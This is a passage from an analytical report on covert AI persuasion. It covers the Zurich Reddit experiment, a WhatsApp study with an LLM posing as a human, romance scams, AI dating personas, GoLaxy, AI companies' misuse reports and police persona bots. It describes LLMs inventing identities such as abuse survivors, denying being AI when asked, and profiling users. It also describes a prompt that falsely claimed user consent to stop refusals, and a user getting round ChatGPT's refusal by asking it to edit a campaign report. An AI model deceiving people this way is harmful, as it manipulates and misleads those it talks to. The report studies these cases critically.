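The chatbot was a scripted caller from before modern LLMs, and even then, customers with more experience of AI reacted less badly. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, a later field experiment, found a much smaller effect on a different outcome. It randomly assigned 11,000 truck drivers to different versions of a call from a truck-sharing platform's chatbot dispatcher. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a chatbot made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. Drivers who might get work from a call have a better reason to stay on the line than people who are being sold a financial product. Adding interjections and filler words, which made the chatbot sound more human, raised the response rate by more than 5%.

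People do not always leave a conversation sooner when they know they are dealing with a machine. In Boissin and colleagues' experiment, 47.5% of those assigned to the "expert" dropped out before the end, compared with 42.7% of those assigned to the AI. But these participants had signed up for a study, and people are less patient with an unexpected message from a stranger.

### Feeling heard

Labeling a message as human or AI has a more consistent effect when people want sympathy. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated who wrote a message from who the recipient thought wrote it. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI.

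*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of penalty in how close people felt to a partner. Students at German universities answered eight increasingly personal questions and, after each, read a partner's answer to the same question. The researchers had collected all the partners' answers in advance, some from real people and some from Google's PaLM 2 playing invented students, so the label could not affect what the partner wrote.

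Participants rated their closeness to their partner on a nine-point scale, averaging 4.17 when the partner was labeled human and 3.72 when it was labeled AI. They also wrote about 8% less when they thought they were talking to an AI, which would give an operator less material for profiling them.

When told they were talking to a human, people felt closer to the students PaLM 2 invented than to real students (4.48 against 3.85). The invented students wrote more about themselves, their feelings and their relationships. Dave's operator also used personal details when he gave Dave a sick father. Kleinert and colleagues conclude that the AI created more closeness than humans did only when people thought it was human. Their data don't fully support this, because the AI's advantage over real people did not differ significantly between the human and AI labels.

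Embarrassment can reverse the preference for humans. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) ran six studies with 3,341 American adults on support after small upsets, such as a rude remark. People were less afraid of being judged when they believed the support came from an AI, and they felt better as a result. They also expected little empathy from a machine, so it was more likely to exceed their expectations.

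Ballot and colleagues had hoped to find this relief but found the opposite. This may be because the AI in their study told people that something they believed was false, whereas an AI that comforts someone after an insult supports them.

Even people who rate a machine's empathy highly may not seek it out. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports this preference for humans and notes that most earlier studies had assigned people to a human or an AI instead of letting them choose. A lonely person who would never open a companion app may still answer a message from someone who seems to be a neighbour.

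These studies measured comfort, closeness and choice, not whether people changed their opinions or handed over money. It is reasonable to expect people to do more for someone they feel close to, but the size of the label's effect on closeness does not show how much more they would do.

### When hiding the machine helps an operator

Experiments that test whether labelling a speaker as AI changes its influence on opinions mostly measure how far a conversation moves the people who take part, not how many people would reply to a stranger. If disclosing that the sender is an AI would halve the number of people who reply, hiding it doubles the sender's total effect, even if disclosure makes no difference to those who do reply. Concealment is therefore likely to help most with unsolicited messages and least with people who have already opened a chatbot to ask it something.

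Writing like a human also makes an AI less persuasive. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made their AI write short messages at human speed, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like, but it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and moved opinions 4.2 points less, a loss of nearly a third of its usual effect of about 14 points. An AI posing as a neighbour has to accept much of this loss, because people will soon suspect an account that posts 300 words within a second of each question.

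Whether Dave is more persuasive when he poses as a human depends on the subject. On the cost of a bus tax, there is evidence that a human label gives little or no advantage, so an openly artificial Dave with long, detailed answers might persuade more of the people willing to read them. If the woman talks about her fears about her mother's care, long lists of facts may matter less than whether she believes Dave has been through the same thing.

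## What happened when hidden AI accounts argued with Reddit users?

In the University of Zurich's experiment, which ran from November 2024 to March 2025, LLMs argued with users of r/changemyview, a Reddit community of 3.8 million members, through accounts that did not reveal the AI. The researchers dropped their plan to publish after the forum found out, so the main evidence on the results is their anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*

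### The forum and its deltas

People go to r/changemyview to have their opinions challenged. A user posts an opinion and the reasons for it, and other users try to change the poster's mind. The forum's rules require every direct reply to dispute at least part of the post. If a comment leads the poster to reconsider, the poster awards it a delta (∆), the Greek letter that stands for change. The forum shows each user's total number of deltas beside their name.

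Deltas give researchers a convenient public record of which comments people say changed their minds. They are a looser measure than attitude change on a scale from 0 to 100, because a poster can award one for a minor concession and nobody checks whether the new opinion lasts. The posters have also said they are open to persuasion, unlike the woman who wrote about the bus tax.

### How the accounts worked

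The researchers used an LLM to filter out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which their models might lack. They randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three groups, keeping the mix of topics and reading difficulty similar across groups.

In the generic arm, the LLMs received only the post's title and text. In the tailored arm, they also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another LLM had made from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. Both arms used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The third arm used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on comments that had won deltas before the experiment.

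For every post, the system wrote 16 draft comments. An LLM judge chose one through a knockout tournament, comparing the drafts in pairs. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted the winning draft after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for the profiling step. They told the LLM to look for clues such as regional slang, local sports teams and mentions of parenting, and to choose from a list of age bands, ethnicities and political positions, with "unknown" as an option. They also falsely told it that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so it didn't need to worry about ethics or privacy. The researchers may have added this claim to stop the LLM from refusing the task.

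Reddit's defences caught most of the accounts early, although its users reportedly voiced no suspicion. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers started with 34 accounts and lost 21 to shadow bans within two weeks. A shadow-banned user can still read the forum, but other users can't see their posts. The researchers said the other 13 accounts averaged 10 to 15 posts a day, which they called negligible on a forum with about 7,000.

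### Two extra deltas

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers then excluded posts that had since disappeared from the forum, which left 478.

| Who wrote the comments | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval | Deltas, if the arms were equal in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs with guessed traits | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 29 |
| LLMs with only the post | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 27 |
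| LLM trained on winning comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 14 |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | – |

The abstract doesn't give the size of each arm, but the confidence intervals are about as wide as three equal arms of 159 posts would produce. On that assumption, the extra deltas from tailoring number

(0.180 − 0.168) × 159 ≈ 2.

A difference of two deltas among 478 posts could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 percentage points in favour of the generic comments to about 9 in favour of the tailored ones. With groups this small, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if tailoring raised the share of winning comments from 17% to about 30%. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports the result under a heading that calls personalised AI the most persuasive. Personalised AI did have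 the highest raw percentage, but that is not evidence that the profiles helped.

A small benefit from tailoring would fit the laboratory results, since the LLMs in the generic arm already had the poster's explanation of their beliefs and reasons. The abstract also doesn't report how often the guesses were right.

Training an LLM on winning comments seems to have made it less persuasive. Its share of deltas was 7.8 points lower than the generic arm's, with an interval from about 0.5 to 15 points. The training was meant to help it match the forum's style, but it may have made the LLM write too much like the forum's human users, whose comments rarely win deltas. In the laboratory, an AI also became less persuasive when researchers made it write more like a human. However, this arm used only GPT-4o, while the others also used two other models, so the choice of model could explain part of the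 gap.

### Did the machines out-argue people?

According to the abstract, the LLM comments were between three and six times as persuasive as human ones. The percentages in the table support this, but several features of the experiment make the ratio a poor measure of how LLMs compare with people.

Each LLM comment was the draft that another LLM rated best out of 16. Most people presumably post the first reply they think of, so the experiment did not compare one LLM reply with one human reply. The selection is still fair if the aim is to learn what a covert operator could achieve, because an operator could easily generate extra drafts.

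Leaving out the 583 deleted posts, 55% of the 1,061 total, could also have inflated the results. The posts were deleted after the accounts had commented, and posters who found the replies annoying may have been more likely to delete their posts and less likely to award a delta. In the worst case, if none of the deleted posts produced a delta, the accounts would have won about 70 deltas on 1,061 posts, a rate of 6.6%. That is still more than twice the human rate, but well below the headline figures.

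The worst case is probably too pessimistic. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for the whole operation, about 67 more than the 478 posts account for, and some of these may have come from posts that later disappeared. It also reports 1,783 comments in total, so 7.7% of them received a delta. This figure is also hard to interpret, because some of the comments seem to have been outside the experiment itself. The comments that the moderators later released come from 1,515 threads in five Reddit communities.

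The human baseline also has problems. The researchers counted only direct replies to the post and credited a reply with any delta the poster awarded in the discussion below it, which slightly favours the humans. But the human average includes hasty one-line replies and comments that arrived after the poster had lost interest. The researchers say their results held when they adjusted for how soon a comment appeared.

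The human success rate depends on which comments researchers count. In *ARGUS* (2026), 2.3% of the comments in a hand-labelled sample from the forum earned deltas, close to the Zurich baseline. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) puts the typical success rate of a counterargument at 10–15%. If that is the better comparison, the generic and tailored LLMs did only somewhat better than an ordinary human making a serious attempt.

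The abstract's comparison with individual users avoids part of this problem. It covers people who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. Experts are those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The tailored arm's rate was higher than those of 99% of these users and 98% of the experts. The generic arm did nearly as well, and the arm trained on winning comments beat 89% of the users and 75% of the experts. These rankings use the LLMs' rates after deleted posts were excluded, and the abstract doesn't specify whether the human rates exclude them too.

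Controlled experiments are better evidence that AI can out-argue skilled people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, is a version of the study with competitive debaters. They also compared an AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and the AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

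Some of the posters on r/changemyview may themselves have been bots. Jaidka and Ahmed report that forum members raised this objection, and the researchers could not rule it out. Researchers studying the forum for other purposes can avoid part of the problem by using old data. *I understand your perspective* (2026), for example, uses comments from before 2016, which no LLM could have written. But bots are unlikely to explain the Zurich result. Even if bots gave a delta to every LLM comment and never to a human one, and real people treated both alike, about one poster in seven would have to be a bot to account for the generic arm's advantage.

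The experiment had no accounts that disclosed they were AI, so it can't show whether concealment earned any of the deltas. This is its most serious gap as evidence about covert AI. It also had no arm in which the LLMs were barred from inventing a life story. The 17% could be due to good arguments, false biographies, the belief that a person had taken the trouble to reply, or some mixture of these.

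Every poster on r/changemyview had also asked for counterarguments, which solved the operator's hardest problem of getting people to discuss the subject at all. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion without that advantage. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use and secretly told some of the chatbots to argue about universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. Of the people with the persuasive chatbot, 40% never had a conversation in which it mentioned the policy.

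### What the accounts wrote

The forum's moderators released an archive of the accounts' comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* first reported that one account described itself as a male survivor of statutory rape and another argued against the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man". A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. NBC Miami's *Researchers secretly infiltrated a popular Reddit forum with AI bots, causing outrage* reported that one account posing as a person argued against the opinion that AI should never interact with people on social media.

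Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 comments from 33 accounts to find out how common such claims were. Half of the comments were longer than 226 words. They used an LLM, Llama 3.3 70B, to label the contents of each comment.

| What the comment contained | Comments | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the other person | 1,429 | 93.3% |
| Appeal to an outside source, such as a law or a study | 1,146 | 74.8% |
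| Partial agreement or a concession | 1,112 | 72.6% |
| Appeal to personal experience | 991 | 64.7% |
| Reference to an identity of the other person | 707 | 46.1% |
| Claim to an identity of its own | 657 | 42.9% |
| Claim to formal training or expertise | 59 | 3.9% |

No LLM has worked at a shelter or grown up in a country, so first-person claims like these are false. The 42.9% is therefore a rough estimate of how often the accounts lied about who they were. They rarely claimed a professional qualification and mostly presented themselves, like Dave, as ordinary people with relevant personal experience.

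According to the paper's abstract, identity "targeting or adoption" appeared in more than two-thirds of the comments. That figure, 67.2%, covers comments with either label, including some that mentioned an identity without claiming one, so it is not the share that posed as someone. The targeting label is also broad. Jaidka and Ahmed define it as a reference to the other person's characteristics, but their examples include comments that merely mention teenagers or American tourists. The 46.1% of comments with that label therefore does not show that the accounts used what they had guessed about the reader.

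The abstract and the tables are also inconsistent about psychological biases. The abstract describes confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, as especially common. In the tables, it appears in only 24.4% of comments, ranking fifth out of eight biases. The most common, at 43.8%, was the availability heuristic, which here means using a vivid case as evidence that something happens often. The mismatch is probably because Jaidka and Ahmed tightened their definitions after a first round of labelling. Under the final rules, a one-sided argument counted as confirmation bias only if it suppressed or dismissed contrary evidence. The abstract may still reflect the looser version, and the counts in the tables are more reliable.

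The counts depend on the LLM's judgement. Two people checked 400 of its bias labels and agreed with about 95% of them, but the researchers had used the same 400 cases to improve the instructions, so they treat that accuracy as an upper limit. They also reviewed the identity labels on 100 comments and found no systematic errors. They did not report a similar check of the personal-experience labels on these comments, relying instead on an earlier validation of the scheme. Two of the examples they print under that label open with general claims about schools and young adults, and the parts shown contain no personal story, so the 64.7% may be too high.

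Jaidka and Ahmed also conclude that the accounts appealed to authority far more often than human users do. Their human figures come from earlier papers on other threads, and they say that AI and human comments still need to be compared within the same threads. The Decoder suggests that the invented identities were part of the tailored arm. The archive doesn't record which arm each comment belonged to, so nobody can use the released comments to check this or to find out whether the false stories won more deltas in any particular arm.

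### The complaint and the warning

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after they had finished posting. The moderators complained to the university and told the forum's users on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes both sides. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators asked the university to advise against publication, review how the study had been approved, and supervise such projects more closely. They argued that publishing the results would encourage others to experiment on the forum without consent.

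According to the abstract, the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But the university told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow the last two recommendations.

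A university official confirmed to Retraction Watch that the university had formally warned the principal investigator (*AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*, 2025). But in its reply to the moderators, the university called the insights important and the risks minimal, and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It also said it had no power to block publication.

Reddit reacted more harshly. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said Reddit had banned the accounts and was sending formal legal demands to the university and the researchers. The company later tightened its checks on whether users are human. Within days of the moderators' announcement, the university said the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025)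 adds that they apologised. The researchers' names have not been made public.

### Was the experiment justified?

The researchers' main defence was that people behave differently when they know someone is studying them. Paid volunteers who have consented to an experiment are a poor guide to how people respond to a hidden persuader, and someone with worse motives would not ask for consent. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the researchers also said the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, since anyone can already use the same models to manipulate elections or incite hatred. They had chosen a forum whose users ask for counterarguments, and a researcher had read every comment.

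Some research ethicists accept part of this argument. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that a study's social value can sometimes justify deception. But Kerasidou called informed consent a cornerstone of research ethics because it expresses respect for people and supports their autonomy, and said that researchers should involve the communities they plan to study. Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist and member of Switzerland's national ethics commission, is stricter. Hurst argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that study participants provide a service, so researchers must inform them of the risks even when the risks are low.

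Posters on r/changemyview had agreed to hear opposing arguments from other people, not to let a machine profile them or invent a history of sexual abuse to win a point. The researchers told the forum that they had instructed the models to avoid deception and that a review had found nothing harmful or deceptive, "other than the potential ethical issue of impersonation itself". If Jaidka and Ahmed's count is roughly right, about 40% of the comments fall under that exception. The checks for harmful content also look weak because, according to The Decoder, one account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

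Critics also pointed to harm to the forum as a whole, which individual posters' consent would not have prevented. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether users would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho that the forum had been a "safe human place" and that the experiment felt like a violation. MacGregor still thought the researchers meant well and were right about the dangers of AI.

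The moderators disputed that the deception was necessary. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything to real users. That method can't show whether the person who wrote a post would have awarded a delta, so it is not a full substitute. The moderators also said they often help researchers who ask first, though they would have refused this request.

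The experiment's design weakens the researchers' defence more than OpenAI's test does. If the purpose was to learn how people respond when they don't know that an AI is persuading them, the experiment needed a comparison with people who did know. Without one, it couldn't measure the effect of deceiving hundreds of people. It did show that LLM comments can win deltas on a live forum without any user voicing suspicion. The researchers could have learned nearly as much about that without the invented trauma, and probably without the profiling, which added about two deltas.

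## Do fraudsters, states and police already use such systems?

The University of Zurich's researchers eventually told the Reddit forum what they had done. Fraudsters, propagandists and undercover police rarely disclose their operations, so the evidence about them comes from former workers, leaked documents, public records and the companies whose models they use. An AI company can read what a customer types into its model, but it usually can't see who received the output or whether it persuaded them.

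### Romance scams

In a romance scam, a fraudster courts a stranger online under a false identity and then asks for money. In the version called romance-baiting, the victim puts savings into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked workers to write the messages.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied how much of this work LLMs already do. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed five victims and 145 insiders. The insiders were 115 low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 people in more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

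The insiders said the work is divided into stages. Workers message strangers in bulk, drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical, and spend weeks or months winning the trust of the rest. Senior staff then take over to get the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did the messaging and trust-building. This work is mostly scripted text conversation, which an LLM could take over. The paper's abstract applies the 87% figure to scam labour in general, but it comes from this one division, and other compounds may be organised differently.

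The workers profile their victims mainly by asking them questions. One survivor said they had to learn a target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue. Choosing targets this way helps a scammer even if everyone gets the same message. The experiments on tailoring hardly cover this use of a profile, since they measure whether a message works better when it fits the reader.

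From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders interviewed in that period said workers used ChatGPT every day. They used it to polish their writing, translate it, and draft replies from the victim's earlier messages. Fewer than 35% described more automated methods, such as one worker using an LLM to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported an LLM running the whole trust-building stage alone. Insiders said the main obstacle was that trafficked workers still cost less than the models. The interviewees came through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so they are not a random sample of the industry, but because they all agreed, it is hard to doubt that ChatGPT use is common.

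Most victims of these compounds are therefore writing to a real person who uses a false identity and gets help from AI. Gressel and colleagues expect the scams to become fully automated as prices fall and police raids make large compounds harder to run.

### A week with a hidden machine

Gressel and colleagues ran an experiment on WhatsApp to find out whether an LLM could win a person's trust without human help. They told participants, mostly from a university community, that the study was about how people form relationships online and would involve chatting with two partners for seven days. One partner was a trained human, and the other was an LLM agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that posed as a human and imitated how people type and when they sleep. Both followed a plan adapted from scammers' methods but kept the conversation platonic. Participants had to chat with each partner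 for at least 15 minutes a day.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, 46% (about ten) installed the app the LLM recommended, and 18% (about four) installed the one the human recommended. Participants also rated the LLM higher on trust and connection (P = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

Some participants had doubts at times. One asked the LLM partner whether it was using AI to answer, and believed its reply that it was typing between work projects. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an LLM, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Choosing between two partners is also much easier than suspecting one unprompted.

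A sample of 22 leaves a lot of room for error. The LLM's true compliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 65%, and the human's from 7% to 39%. Since the same people met both partners, the better test looks at those who installed only one of the two apps. Suppose that all four people who installed the human's app also installed the LLM's. Then six people installed only the LLM's and nobody installed only the human's. If neither partner had an advantage, the chance of a split that lopsided in either direction would be

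2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03.

If even one person had installed only the human's app, the split would be seven to one and the p-value would be 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Gressel and colleagues call the difference in compliance significant, but by this test it is significant only if nobody did so. The difference in trust is better supported.

The LLM and the human also recommended different apps, and some people may have had more use for the LLM's productivity app than for the human's puzzle app. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew, though the researchers say this was for lack of time or interest. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, while real scammers have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers would probably do better. That makes the scams more dangerous, but it also means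 that the LLM outperformed only beginners in this study.

The experiment is good evidence that an LLM can pass as a human acquaintance for a week and win at least as much trust as a novice can. The LLM's compliance rate was two and a half times the human rate, but this is weak evidence that LLMs would make romance scams that much more successful, because installing a free app is a small favour compared with investing one's savings. As in the Reddit experiment, nobody knew they were talking to an AI, so the result can't show how much the concealment contributed.

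The researchers also tested three commercial content filters on 250 invented romance-scam conversations. The filters did not correctly flag any of them, because friendly messages look harmless.

### Dating for profit

Some operators have already automated more of the work than the compounds had. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam, probably run from Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating agency to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The conversation then moved to the messaging app Telegram, where workers used ChatGPT and some automation to press the men for larger and larger payments. The scammers also estimated how much they could take from each man in a final payment. OpenAI thinks they were probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it could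 not verify its main evidence, which is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT.

In a scam that OpenAI exposed in 2025, the opening message was more like Dave's. The scammers often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and approached them by replying to their social media posts about golf. ChatGPT helped write the messages. Because the scammers could use the posts as a subject and an excuse to start talking, they didn't have to pay for an advertisement.

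Anthropic found a much larger operation in April 2026 and described it that September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The figures here come from *Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (2026), a summary by the Chinese business site Huxiu. An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which over 4,700 AI personas chatted with at least 25,000 real users. In the two weeks that Anthropic observed, the personas produced about 2.36 million messages, or up to 94 per user and about 36 a day per persona.

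About three-quarters of the accounts available for matching were AI-driven. When a user asked for a video call or wanted to move to another platform, a human employee could step in. The user would then see a real person, who had probably written few of the messages. The apps sold virtual coins for matches and messages, so the studio had a reason to keep people talking.

The dating apps are strong evidence that covert AI can hold strangers' attention on a large scale. Getting people to start a conversation was the expensive part of the political experiments, but the apps' users were already looking for one. The number of messages doesn't show how much these users spent, or whether they would have spent less if their matches had been human.

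### GoLaxy

The state-linked system that most closely matches those covered in this report is known mainly from internal files of GoLaxy, a Beijing company. Vanderbilt University researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson described the files in August 2025. Defense One (2025) reports that a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010. The company appears to follow the government's security priorities, although there is no public confirmation that the government controls it directly.

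According to the files, as summarised in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026), GoLaxy collects people's social media data, builds profiles from it, and uses them to engage and manipulate those people through AI personas that adapt to the conversation. The Record adds that the profiles are psychological and draw on millions of data points. If the system works as described, it infers people's traits, tailors messages to them and hides that the personas are AI, without relying on people in scam compounds.

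Profiling is the best-documented part of GoLaxy's work. In an essay carried by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), the researchers reported that the company had profiles of more than 5,000 Taiwanese accounts, at least 117 members of the US Congress and over 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders. They found active use only in the Indo-Pacific, though they thought the company was preparing to expand. GoLaxy denied providing technical support for activities in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

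Axios reported in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that it could not verify the documents, which were not public at the time. Goldstein and Benson have since released them in *The GoLaxy Documents*. Outsiders can now check what the company wrote, but not whether its claims were true. According to a New York Times report copied in the AI Incident Database, GoLaxy publicly presents itself as a firm that collects data and analyses public sentiment. The internal files contain its claim that it can reshape opinion on the government's behalf.

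Private claims can be more candid than public ones, but they can also be sales pitches. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a Chinese market in which for-profit firms supply the state with censorship, surveillance and propaganda tools. Firms in that market need to impress customers, as Cambridge Analytica did. A profile of a member of Congress is also easy to assemble, since politicians' opinions are public. The GoLaxy files are good evidence of the company's intentions and data collection, but they contain no known measurement of whether its personas changed anyone's opinion.

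### What OpenAI and Anthropic found

Most of the operations that AI companies have caught are less ambitious. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including fraudsters, hackers and propagandists. KERO's *Evolution not revolution* quotes OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo describing their use of ChatGPT as "new tools to do the same old job", such as generating social media posts instead of writing them by hand.

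OpenAI rates influence operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, according to how far their content spreads. Category 1 means an operation stayed on one platform and nobody outside it picked up its content. The scale doesn't measure whether people believed what they saw.

| Operation, and when OpenAI reported it | Main use of ChatGPT | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese campaigns on data centres and tariffs, June 2026 | Comments and images, some posted by accounts posing as Americans | 1 |
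| Russian campaign for a supposed think tank, August 2026 | Promotional posts and replies to real users | Low 3 |
| Accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian media network, February 2026 | Batches of comments for seemingly unconnected accounts | High 3 |
| Russian front organisation in Latin America, October 2026 | Internal reports | 5 |

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers the two Chinese campaigns. One set of accounts blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in presenting criticism of them as foreign propaganda. Its finding that most of the posts drew little or no visible engagement goes against that interest and is therefore more credible.

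OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign that promoted the "International Burke Institute", which claimed to be based in Israel. Its operators used AI to generate ordinary posts and replies to real users of the newsletter platform Substack. The replies came from the institute's own account and typically asked people to follow it. They hid the Russian operators and the use of AI, but they advertised the channel more than they tried to change anyone's opinion.

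The operation with the highest rating used AI least for talking to the public. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes how Russian operatives ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that this was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted. The operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that they used it to make fake leaked documents, but that local employees seem to have written much of the centre's published research. The employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. An Iranian operation in the same report placed almost 100 articles under false names. Both operations relied on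 people and publications that were already credible.

A small comparison within the Rybar case shows how much an account's existing audience matters. An operator generated seven posts with one prompt, and six accounts on X published one each. The most viewed post had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827. Differences between the posts may also explain some of the gap, but the same model wrote them all.

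OpenAI also found that refusing to help doesn't necessarily stop an operation. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. The model refused. Weeks later, the same user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models run on the operators' own machines. But the campaign videos OpenAI found had at most four views each, and its most popular cartoon on one art site had 108. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

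One of Anthropic's cases is closer to covert conversation. According to Software Plaza's *Claude AI Exploited in Global Influence Campaign Using 100+ Fake Political Personas*, Claude managed more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X for paying clients. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, though engagement can mean as little as a like. The personas held moderate views tailored to each country, not to individual readers.

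Other operators use AI to profile people without talking to them. A government that wants to find critics, for example, may need only the profile. Huxiu reports that Iranian-linked users had Claude go through large amounts of social media content and pick out accounts for continued analysis. Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026) also mentions state-sponsored surveillance among the cases in Anthropic's September report.

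### The 2026 midterms

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, officials worried that foreign governments would use these methods on American voters. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported in mid-October that all three countries were active online around the elections, with Russia the most aggressive. They had used models such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan propaganda campaigns abroad, but it was unclear whether they were using those tactics on the midterms.

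The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a Russia-linked video, probably made with AI, that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. It appeared on October 20, the day after early voting began. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated the false claims to users. These users knew they were using an AI, but the origin of the claims was hidden from them, so neither disclosing that the tools were AI nor being better at spotting machine-written text would have helped them.

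None of these reports documents a covert AI arguing with American voters one at a time. Such a system would be hard to find, because private conversations leave less public evidence than videos do. Fewer people may also have been sharing what they found. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners had weakened before the vote.

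### Undercover police personas

American police have bought AI systems for covert work. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* draws on dozens of public records requests to describe Overwatch, a product sold to police by the New York company Massive Blue. Departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for it. Its AI personas contact suspects by text message and on social media to collect intelligence from them. The intended targets include suspected drug and human traffickers, as well as "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists.

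Massive Blue designs its personas to suit a setting. Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here* describes one called Jason, a shy, bilingual teenager whose parents came from Ecuador and who likes anime and hiking. Massive Blue and its police customers have kept quiet about how the system works, so it is unclear how much it infers about a particular suspect before messaging them as Jason.

Overwatch is built to get people to talk, whereas Dave is trying to change a vote. Concealment matters more for this purpose than it seems to for political argument, because a trafficker is unlikely to discuss a delivery with an AI that says it works for the police. Undercover officers already hide who they are and what they want, but an AI persona takes much less labour, so a department can start conversations with people it would never have assigned an officer to. That matters more for protesters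 than for traffickers, because protesters are far more numerous and most have committed no crime.

404 Media reports that Overwatch had not led to any known arrests as of summer 2024, so police were paying for a system of unproven value. It could have helped investigations in ways that arrest records don't show, and police may have kept its successes secret, but the company had good reason to advertise any arrest.

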